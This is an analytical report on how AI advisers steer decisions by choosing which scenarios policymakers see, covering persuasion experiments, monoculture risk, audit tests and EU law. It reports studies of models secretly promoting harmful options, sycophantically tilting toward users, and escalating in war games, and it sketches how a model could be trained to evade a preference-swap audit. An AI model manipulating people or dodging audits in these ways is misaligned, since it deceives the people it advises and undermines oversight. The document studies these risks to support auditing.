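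The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark showed that a model can also recommend restraint on one run and nuclear escalation on the next. A leader who saw only one of those answers would not know the other existed.

Earlier experiments are now mostly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let five models, including GPT-4, run simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive. The comparison also shows that people escalate in war games, which Payne's games can't show because only models played them.

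In all these experiments the models made the decisions. Johnson, Holmes and Wheeler write about people who read a model's output, and there is much less evidence about how those people behave. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson treats this as a risk, since a commander may need to act quickly, but he also warns that leaders will trust such systems too readily. Both could be true of different people, but in this game, at least, people didn't simply accept what they were shown.

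### Time to ask what was left out

The leaders in that game had time to pause. Payne's results suggest that deadlines affect models as well as people, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a fixed end. In a real crisis, the enemy's weapons may set the deadline. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Russia's faster missiles and anti-satellite weapons have left less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War.

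A commander can check a proposed course of action fairly quickly by asking whether the aircraft have enough fuel or whether the weapon works in cloud. Identifying a missing option takes longer, because someone has to think of another plan and check that it is feasible. At the pace of the human teams in DASH 3, that takes about 19 minutes. A commander with five minutes can reject the options on the screen but can't get a properly developed alternative from the staff. The commander could ask the software for more options, but it may well return variations on the ones it has already generated.

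If a tool drafts in one minute what used to take 19, the staff could spend the other 18 looking for a plan that the tool missed. At the Air Force's experiment in May 2026, the time saved went to more taskings instead. One captain said that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, which is about ten minutes each, including whatever checking the team did.

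Maven's 1,000 targets in a day average one every 86 seconds. This rate shows how many decisions the reviewers had to share, but not how long anyone spent on each one, because many officers presumably worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before the war. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

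Cutting the staff could make the problem worse. Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters that would be easier to hide and move, with more expertise per officer. They want to keep most of the people who coordinate information and are accountable for it, and to cut mainly those who produce it. But the officers who used to compile the intelligence and draft the rejected plans are the most likely to notice that something is missing. Richards and Arrington propose testing the new structure in one headquarters first. The trial could measure both how quickly the remaining officers finish and how often they come up with a workable plan that the software left out.

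## How much influence an AI adviser gains by selecting

No published experiment seems to have given policymakers different selections of AI-written scenarios and compared what they decided. The available experiments concern city budgets, purchases and political opinions. In most of them the AI also argued for something, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from selection.

### Slanted advice on a city budget

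In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Each person drew up a budget, discussed it with a language model and then submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed the model to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral, without telling participants it might lean.

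The table shows how budgets changed when the model leaned against the participant's own party. The figures are average changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
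| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8 per cent of the money moved away from the services that the participants' own party tends to favour and into the other two.

The model could not remove an option, because all four services stayed in every budget. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the persuasive techniques of the slanted and neutral models. The models did differ in which considerations they stressed, such as security for the conservative one, so they selected reasons rather than options. But nearly half of the participants also asked the model for its opinion of the budget, so plain recommendations may explain some of the influence. About 54 per cent of those with a slanted model noticed the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who did not notice.

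### Hidden aims and sponsored books

In other experiments, the AI clearly influenced people mostly by argument. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems with four fixed options, one good and three harmful. Some talked to an AI that secretly promoted a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, they switched to a harmful option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people with a neutral AI. In financial decisions, the figures were about 60 and 30 per cent. Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective than giving it only the hidden aim. Everyone could see all four options throughout, so omission can't explain the result.

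*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of a product's position in a list separately from the effect of arguing for it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from it. When a search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 27 per cent did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, the figure rose to 61 per cent, and labelling the books as sponsored lowered it only to 56 per cent.

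The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book, and often attached warnings to its rivals. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives, but this is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. An option that gets one dull line in a brief is technically included but has little chance of being chosen.

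The order of results seems to matter more for opinions than for book choices. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the number of people who held the favoured view rose from 135 to 159 after participants used slanted search results. Someone reading up on a question may stop after the first few results, whereas someone choosing a book has a reason to keep browsing.

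### One-sided facts

The largest experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models that tried to persuade them. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

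The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to have made them persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. An adviser that never lies could therefore be about as effective as one that does, if enough true facts support its preferred side. The experiment didn't compare one-sided facts with a balanced selection, so it can't show how much of the effect came from leaving out the other side.

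An AI may not need to try to persuade people to influence them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade, while an AI that had to persuade without evidence reduced it by 3.8 points. The AI's choice of facts matters much more in a decision about a flood wall, where there are true and relevant facts on both sides, than with a conspiracy theory, where nearly all the good evidence points the same way.

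Slanted writing assistants influence people by suggesting sentences that those people could have written themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. When an assistant suggested text for only one side, people's posts and later opinions moved towards that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, March 2026) repeated the finding with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that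 ready-made arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

Selection and wording are hard to separate here, because the assistant both chose a side and phrased it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen, which would make selection important. An official who edits a model's list of scenarios may likewise never try to think of others.

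### The nearest tests of selection alone

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closest to isolating the effect of selection. They showed 2,004 Americans a page of twelve search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some people also saw an AI summary that repeated only the benefits or only the harms and added no new information.

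Summaries of benefits moved attitudes by 0.38 on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms moved them by 0.40 in the other direction. These are small effects, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also moved support for restricting the product or practice by 0.34, but summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on it.

The experiment shows that a one-sided selection can influence people even when the opposing points appear on the same page. The effect might be larger in a brief, where readers don't see what was left out. But the summary also repeated and highlighted the selected points, so some of the effect may have come from repetition.

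*Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied how omissions affect decisions. Its assistants left out critical information because of preferences they had stored about the user. A second model, playing a non-expert, read the answers and made a plan. Its plans were harmful 20 per cent of the time when the assistant had no stored preferences and 23 per cent of the time in one of the other conditions, with no reliable increase in the rest. This second model was capable and could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. Human readers might do worse, judging by the mechanics with the pruned fault tree.

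### The argument that selection gives influence

Without a direct test, the case for worrying about AI selection depends on four claims: the decision depends on which futures people consider, readers can't see the full set of scenarios the AI chose from, another selection is hard to get, and readers trust the AI. The adviser has less influence if any of these claims is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a different selection would change the best policy in 40 per cent of decisions, that readers don't look for one in 80 per cent of cases, and that they follow the brief in half. If the three are independent, the adviser's selection determines 16 per cent of decisions.

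**When policies are close, the choice of which futures people consider can change the decision.** In the example of the town with six futures, leaving out one changed the winner. In the investment experiment, experts' opinions followed the scenario they had used. In the Lake Problem, however, the ranking of plans hardly changed between sampling methods. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows theoretically that a shortlist of two options can lead a shopper to the worse product even if the best one is on it, because of how the two compare. Checking that a brief includes the best policy may therefore not be enough to rule out steering.

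**Readers can't see the pool of scenarios an AI chose from.** There may never have been a longer list, because a language model asked for three scenarios may write only those three. Readers often don't feel anything is missing. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries and product reviews, 85 per cent of participants said they had all the information they needed.

Human staff also choose which scenarios to present, and they seldom record the ones they drop. But a minister can ask the official who wrote the brief what other scenarios came up, and the official may remember. A model asked the same question can produce a plausible list of rejected scenarios whether or not it considered them.

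An AI may also select more fairly than the people it replaces. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) checked 41,331 summaries of news articles and found that they were generally accurate and removed partisan slant far more often than they added it. This is good evidence that AI can improve on a slanted human source. But a calm and accurate summary can still leave out a scenario that matters to the decision, such as a flood.

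**Getting another selection takes time and effort.** This is the weakest of the four claims, because anyone can ask a chatbot for ten more scenarios in a few seconds. Most of the work is in reading and checking them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that legislators face ever more proposals with limited time, which is why an AI adviser appeals to them. People also tend to stop at the first answer. *Straight to the Product* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding from July 2025 that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

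People who do ask for more scenarios may ask for ones like those they have already seen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research showing that people trying to discover the rule behind a series of numbers mostly propose examples that fit their own guess, and don't notice that this can't prove them wrong. Similarly, a councillor who thinks of floods as caused by rain would probably ask about other rainstorms. It would be more useful to ask which floods would get over the wall, but the councillor would have to think of that question.

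The opposition on the council could also expose an omission by consulting a different model. That works best when somebody wants the first brief to be wrong and the two models tend to omit different things, but models often give similar answers. Asking a second model to review the brief is less promising. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI reviewers on clinical notes. A reviewer told to report omissions scored 0.56 at detecting them, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.89 on content that was present. The second model would be more useful if it wrote its own scenarios before seeing the first set.

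Readers trust an AI that selects scenarios for them, but trust is not the same as influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet donated no different amounts to charity from people who had talked to a human or received no advice. AI can influence people more when it sets out to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions.

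Losing trust reduces a model's influence but doesn't eliminate it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models were 23 to 28 per cent less able to talk people out of a misconception if they had read that the model was biased against their party. Warnings have had mixed results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warning people that models may present information selectively helped. Warnings about the slanted writing assistants didn't. Warnings may be less useful against omissions than against arguments, because a reader who has been warned still has to work out what was left out.

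### Many offices with one model

Human advisers have blind spots too, but these usually differ from one adviser to another. Suppose each of fifty coastal towns has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the danger of a failed dam. If the towns rely on their own engineers, whose mistakes are independent, about ten will overlook it, and the other forty will be prepared and could warn them. If all fifty rely on one model with the same 20 per cent chance, the average is still ten, but either all of them will overlook the danger or none will, so there is a one in five chance that nobody on the coast has thought about the dam.

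*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off overall because they all make the same mistakes, even if the algorithm is better than anything each of them had before.

Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), which concludes that the common objections either fail or aren't decisive. In the coastal example, a shared model with only a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the dam would halve the average number of unprepared towns. Whether that is worth a 10 per cent chance of fifty unprepared towns depends on how much worse it is for them all to be unprepared at once. It is probably much worse if they share rescue crews and an insurer.

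Planners who use the same model don't necessarily produce similar plans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which studied data-science competitions, found that the choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. A ministry that uses a model to polish its own scenarios should therefore be less affected than one that asks the model which scenarios to consider. Models also adapt to their users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, the standard model leaned towards the user's first inclination in all 30. The same model might therefore present different floods to two towns with opposite views about walls, but still leave out the dam for both.

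People relied on the same scenarios before AI, as the histories of IS92a and RCP8.5 show. Those scenarios were public, so critics could notice and object when everybody used the same one. But if hundreds of offices ask a chatbot in private, none of them can see that the others have received the same three flood scenarios.

### Influence without intention

Selection can steer decisions even if nobody wants a particular outcome. A model that usually describes river floods steers towns towards river defences, whether or not its developer knows about the pattern. Random errors in selection would partly cancel out over many decisions, but a consistent bias pushes those decisions in the same direction.

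AI systems have several such habits. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, most models contacted only a few of the available businesses and tended to accept early proposals. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that AI agents favour items from certain sources even when alternatives meet the same requirements.

Selection can also happen as information passes from one AI to the next. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a short news article through chains of 100 AI relays told to share the important parts. On average, fewer than nine of 26 details survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 relays. Names tended to survive, while evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared. When they sent competing political arguments through the chains, strong arguments survived and weaker but valid ones dropped out. Human readers found the relayed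 texts more credible but less balanced than the originals. Few offices would use 100 relays, but the same kind of filtering happens when one model summarises a report, a second ranks it and a third turns it into a brief.

The best evidence against unintended influence is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which American voters discussed policy issues with language models. Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, although many of them take strongly partisan positions on particular topics. The experiment was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect defined in advance as meaningful.

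This makes it unlikely that a model's ordinary political slant changes voters' minds much in a single conversation. It is less clear whether the same holds for scenarios, because voters usually know that a political issue has another side, whereas a council may not know that storm surges can travel up a river. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, which suggests that this difference in knowledge matters. A researcher could test the effect of selection by saving a pool of two hundred flood scenarios, then having a model pick three for some councils and picking three at random for others. If the descriptions all had the same length and style and no brief recommended a policy, any consistent difference in what the councils chose to build would come from the selection.

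## How a selection of scenarios could be audited

The river town's council votes only once, so nobody can repeat its decision with different briefs. But an auditor can repeat the selection of scenarios and test whether another defensible selection from the same pool would have changed the decision. A selection is defensible if it follows a rule that people could accept before they knew which policy it favoured, such as "one low, one middle and one high future".

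It is easier to check whether a different selection would have changed the decision than whether the selection was fair. Nobody knows the full range of possible futures, so nobody can prove that three flood scenarios represent it, and intentions are hard to prove too. A biased selection also does no harm if the decision would have been the same with a fair one.

### Saving the pool and fixing the rule

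The audit has to begin before anyone knows how the policies perform. The office saves the prompts, the model's name, version and settings, and every scenario the model wrote, including the rejected ones. It also writes down the selection rule and dates it. If the pool is confidential, the office can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. An auditor who later receives the files can check that they are the originals.

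The date the rule was written matters because people can find a neutral-sounding rule for almost any selection after making it. In the example with six futures, an engineer who wanted the wall could use "every second future, starting with s2". Engineers who write the rule first can still guess that high seas favour the wall, so an early date makes steering harder but doesn't rule it out.

The rule also has to be precise. Almost any selection could satisfy "three contrasting floods", while taking the median flood from each third of the list leaves almost no choice.

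To get a pool from a language model, the office would have to ask for a hundred scenarios, save them, and select a few in a separate step. It would also have to save every run, since a transcript like the German energy panel's covers only one. An auditor could check for missing runs by comparing the saved ones with the provider's bill, which shows how much the office used the model. Runs an adviser made on a private account would not appear on that bill.

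### Counting the permitted selections

With a written rule, the auditor can list every set of scenarios the rule permits and work out which policy wins in each. In the example with six futures, s1 and s2 are low, s3 and s4 are middle, and s5 and s6 are high. A rule that requires one of each permits eight sets. The totals are for the wall, staged defences and waiting, in that order.

| Futures shown | Totals | Winner on average | Winner on largest regret |
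|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s3, s5 | 1, 5, 8 | Waiting | Waiting |
| s1, s3, s6 | 4, 4, 2 | Wall and staged defences tie | Staged defences |
| s1, s4, s5 | 4, 6, 7 | Waiting | Waiting |
| s1, s4, s6 | 7, 5, 1 | Wall | Staged defences |
| s2, s3, s5 | 4, 7, 6 | Staged defences | Staged defences |
| s2, s3, s6 | 7, 6, 0 | Wall | Wall |
| s2, s4, s5 | 7, 8, 5 | Staged defences | Staged defences |
| s2, s4, s6 | 10, 7, −1 | Wall | Wall |

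Judged by average results, the wall comes first in three sets, staged defences and waiting come first in two each, and one set is a tie. The engineers could have followed the rule and still written a brief that favoured any of the three policies. A council that knew this would probably ask to see more than three futures.

The tally doesn't show which policy is best, though. The wall wins most often, but staged defences have the highest average over all six futures. Staged defences are the best policy only in s3 and s4, so they win a set of three only when its futures from the two ends roughly cancel out, and sets are often lopsided. If the council has results for the whole pool, it should use those.

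A tighter rule helps somewhat. If the low and high futures must be equally far from the middle (s1 with s6, or s2 with s5), four sets remain. Staged defences win two, the wall wins one, and one is a tie, so waiting can no longer win. But choosing this rule over the looser one also favours some policies over others.

Auditing a larger pool takes a computer program. If the engineers divide two hundred floods into three bands of nearly equal size, a rule of one flood per band permits almost 300,000 sets. A computer can check them all quickly if the engineers have already worked out how every policy does in every flood. There are too many ways to pick five scenarios from five thousand to check them all, but a random sample of 1,000 permitted sets estimates each policy's share of wins to within about three percentage points.

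Scenarios written as stories, like the Finnish ones, don't come with such results. The auditor would have to ask several people to judge how well each policy does in each story, and their disagreements might affect the tally more than the selection does.

### Removing one source at a time

In a leave-one-out test, the auditor removes every scenario that came from one source, applies the same selection rule to the rest, and checks whether the decision changes. A source can be a model, a research team, a document or a single expert. Applying this test to the IPCC's scenarios changed the median cut in coal from 95 to 83 per cent. An office that used three language models to write its flood scenarios would run the test three times, once for each model.

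Suppose a different expert supplied each of the six futures in the example, and the council sees all but one of them. The wall wins on average if s1, s2 or s3 is missing, and it ties with staged defences if s4 is missing. Waiting wins if s6 is missing. Staged defences keep their lead only if s5 is missing, so five of the six experts could have changed or tied the result by not contributing.

The test can miss a source that has a near-copy. If two models supply the same rain-flood scenarios, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies them. So the auditor should also remove related sources together, such as all the models from one developer.

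### Comparing the shown set with random draws

Suppose the town's present wall holds in 120 of the 200 modelled floods, and the brief describes three floods, all of which the wall withstands. Choosing three floods at random would produce this result about 21 per cent of the time. If the same engineers produced five such briefs in a row, each drawing on a similar pool, the probability of this happening by random selection would be about 1 in 2,200. The test is therefore useful to an auditor who can examine many briefs from one adviser, but of little use for judging a single brief.

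A planner may also have good reasons not to choose scenarios at random. If they pick scenarios because a plan fails in them, the set will be much more pessimistic than a random one. A fair audit would compare the planner's set with sets drawn at random from those the planner's own rule permits.

Even then, a deliberate choice can go undetected when the pool is small. Of the eight permitted sets in the table, the set of s2, s4 and s6 gives the wall its largest average lead. A random draw would produce that set one time in eight, so an engineer who picked it to promote the wall would look the same as one who drew it at random.

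### Swapping the client's preference

Unlike a human adviser, an AI adviser can repeat the same job hundreds of times. The auditor runs the brief many times. In half the runs it includes a sentence stating that the council favours a wall, in the other half a sentence stating that the council favours waiting, and nothing else changes. Someone who doesn't know which version a scenario came from then records whether it favours the wall. If the council's preference has no effect on the model, the share of scenarios that favour the wall should be about the same in both versions.

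The share varies by chance, so the test needs many runs. If the true shares are 50 and 60 per cent, the auditor needs about 390 runs per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Detecting a gap between 50 and 70 per cent takes about 93 runs per version, while a gap between 50 and 55 per cent takes about 1,560. These figures count one scenario per run, because scenarios from the same run tend to be alike and so aren't independent observations.

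The auditor should also run a version that mentions no preference. If 60 per cent of scenarios favour the wall when the council wants one, but only 50 per cent do when it wants to wait or when no preference is mentioned, the model is shifting its selection towards the council's preference only when the council wants a wall.

A model with a constant bias passes this test. If it never mentions storm surges, whatever the council wants, swapping the preference won't reveal the omission.

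### Using a second selector

The auditor can also give the saved pool and the rule to someone who hasn't seen the first selection and ask them to make their own. The auditor should then compare the policies that the two lists favour, because the lists themselves will rarely match. If both selectors pick three floods from two hundred at random, they have less than a 5 per cent chance of sharing even one. If two quite different sets both support the wall, the decision doesn't seem to depend much on who chose the scenarios. If they support different policies, the council can read both sets before it votes.

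A second language model is the cheapest selector but not the most independent, since models often give similar answers. An opponent of the plan would be better, because they have a reason to look for the permitted set of scenarios that most weakens the case for it. A department could also use its own staff, if some of them can still select scenarios themselves. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* advises policymakers to preserve the ability to work without a model.

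### Who could run the tests

| Test | Who could run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the saved pool and rule | An audit office | The published fingerprint, the files and the usage bill |
| Counting selections | An audit office or a university | The pool, the rule, and each policy's result in each scenario |
| Removing one source | An audit office or a university | The same, plus the source of each scenario |
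| Random draws | An auditor who oversees many briefs | The pools, rules and shown sets of past briefs |
| Swapped preference | Anyone who can use the same model | The exact prompt, the model version and its settings |
| Second selector | The opposition, or another department | The pool and the rule, but not the first selection |

The swapped-preference test is the only one that doesn't need the pool. A journalist with the prompt could run it, but only while the provider still offers the version of the model that produced the brief, so an auditor should run it soon after the brief appears.

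Military staffs can't publish their scenario pools, but an inspector with the right clearance could examine them. A commander with five minutes to decide has no time for an audit, so the inspector would have to test the software on exercises beforehand or go through the saved options after the operation.

### How developers test for one-sided answers

At least two AI companies have published tests of whether answers to political questions are one-sided. These tests don't cover the selection of scenarios, but an auditor could borrow from them.

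OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A language model grades the answers for five kinds of bias. The one closest to scenario selection is "asymmetric coverage", in which an answer stresses one legitimate viewpoint or omits others when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided account.

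OpenAI found that asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common kinds of bias, along with stating personal opinions and escalating the user's charged language. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the worst scores for two older models were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because few questions have a political slant.

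The test would miss much of what matters in a policy brief. OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, but much of the selection for a brief that draws on the web happens at that stage. The grader can detect a missing side of a famous debate because it has information about both sides, but it would need information about surges at this river mouth to detect that the brief omits them. The AI reviewers that searched clinical notes for omissions did little better than chance.

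Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a method more like the swapped-preference test. The evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and a grader checks whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic runs such evaluations before each launch. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two newer Anthropic models.

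A model can get a high score for even-handedness without giving balanced answers. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its answers. Leaving them out is often appropriate, because many of the prompts ask for one side's case, but a score that allows this is a poor measure for scenarios. A model could give a council that favours walls three flood scenarios in which walls work, and give a council that opposes them three equally well-described scenarios in which walls fail. It could score 100 per cent for even-handedness while failing the swapped-preference test as badly as possible.

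Using models as graders makes these tests cheap and fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and their disagreements can matter. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was little more than a statement that the issue was complex, or one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. An auditor who wanted a clean result could choose the more lenient grader, so the choice of grader belongs in the written plan along with the selection rule.

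Another approach is to ask users. Harrison (2025) reports a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. But users are no better placed than a grader to notice that a flood scenario has been left out.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible because a moderate opinion is also a political position. Scenarios present the same difficulty, since a middle scenario isn't neutral either. An audit that compares permitted selections with one another partly avoids this problem, because auditors don't have to define a neutral selection.

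### Guidance and public records

The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) apply more directly to policy work. Under these principles, officials should identify what a model has under-represented at each stage and look for it in other sources. A named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to. The more the model affected a policy's substance, rather than just its wording, the more the office should disclose about the model's role.

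These are sensible duties, but none of them tests a selection. An official could name the responsible person, disclose that a model chose the floods, and still not know whether three other floods would have favoured a different policy. The paper similarly discloses that a model helped to collect and synthesise its source material, but a reader can't tell from this which sources the model left out.

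British public bodies also disclose their use of AI through the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which they use to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools, including what each tool does and how people oversee it. An auditor could learn from such a record that a department uses a model to write scenarios. But the record describes the tool, not each brief, so the auditor would still have to ask for the pool of scenarios.

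### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could be too short for an audit of policy. Finland, for example, makes decisions on security of supply every five years, and the logs behind one decision could be gone long before the next.

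The logging duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers explain in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national authorities' arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

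Even after those dates, a system that selects scenarios for policymakers will usually not count as high-risk. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers eight areas, including policing, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as exhaustive and bases classification on the provider's intended purpose. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. The justice and democracy area covers systems that assist courts or aim to influence elections and referendums, but not systems that advise a minister or a council.

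The boundary between high-risk and other systems is sometimes odd. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a collection of examples, classes a system that picks out the laws and precedents relevant to a judge's case as high-risk because it influences the decision. A system that selects flood scenarios for a council influences a decision in much the same way, and that decision may affect far more people. Yet the system that briefed the council on the wall would not count as high-risk, while a campaign's chatbot would if it tried to persuade residents to vote for the wall in a referendum. The Commission can extend the list of high-risk uses only under conditions set by the Act.

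The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 changes didn't roll back any rule already in force.

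An adviser who deliberately used a model to hide storm surges from the council might well break this rule. A model that writes about rain out of a habit learned from its training text probably wouldn't break it, because that habit is hard to call a manipulative technique. In either case, someone would have to show that the council would have decided differently with other scenarios. Counting the permitted selections would provide some evidence of that, though it can't show how the councillors would have voted.

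### What an audit can miss

The most serious limit is that the pool of scenarios may be slanted. If none of the two hundred floods involves a failed dam, every permitted selection leaves the dam out, and the decision can look solid when it isn't. The auditor can invite outsiders to add scenarios, and can also calculate how large an effect a missing scenario would need to have to change the decision. In the example with six futures, staged defences beat the wall by a total of €1 million, so one extra future in which the wall did better by more than that would put the wall ahead. The council could then ask whether such a future is believable, which is easier than guessing everything that might be missing.

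The auditor still has to judge which futures are plausible, and that judgement can steer the result. An auditor who admits every strange future will find a permitted selection to support almost any policy, so every decision will look fragile, while most decisions will look safe if only familiar futures are admitted. Reporting the tally under both a narrow and a wide rule would show how much the result depends on the rule. In the example, if the rule permits any three of the six futures, there are 20 sets. The wall comes out best in eight, waiting in seven and staged defences in four, with one tie.

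An auditor may also want to ask the model why it chose its scenarios, though its written reasons may not reveal what drove the choice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The tests described here compare what a model selects under different conditions, so they don't depend on its explanations.

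Advisers who know the tests can also prepare for them. A developer could train a model to ignore a client's preference when it is explicit in the prompt but not when it is only implied. An auditor would have to vary the wording and keep some versions secret.

Padding the pool of scenarios is even simpler. Suppose the town's engineers add four near-copies of s6, the highest sea level, with the same results. The rule of one low, one middle and one high future now permits 24 sets instead of eight, and the wall wins 15 of them when judged by average result. Its share of wins rises from 38 to 63 per cent without any new evidence about the sea. The auditor can prevent this by merging near-copies before counting, but must then decide how much two floods have to differ to count as separate scenarios.
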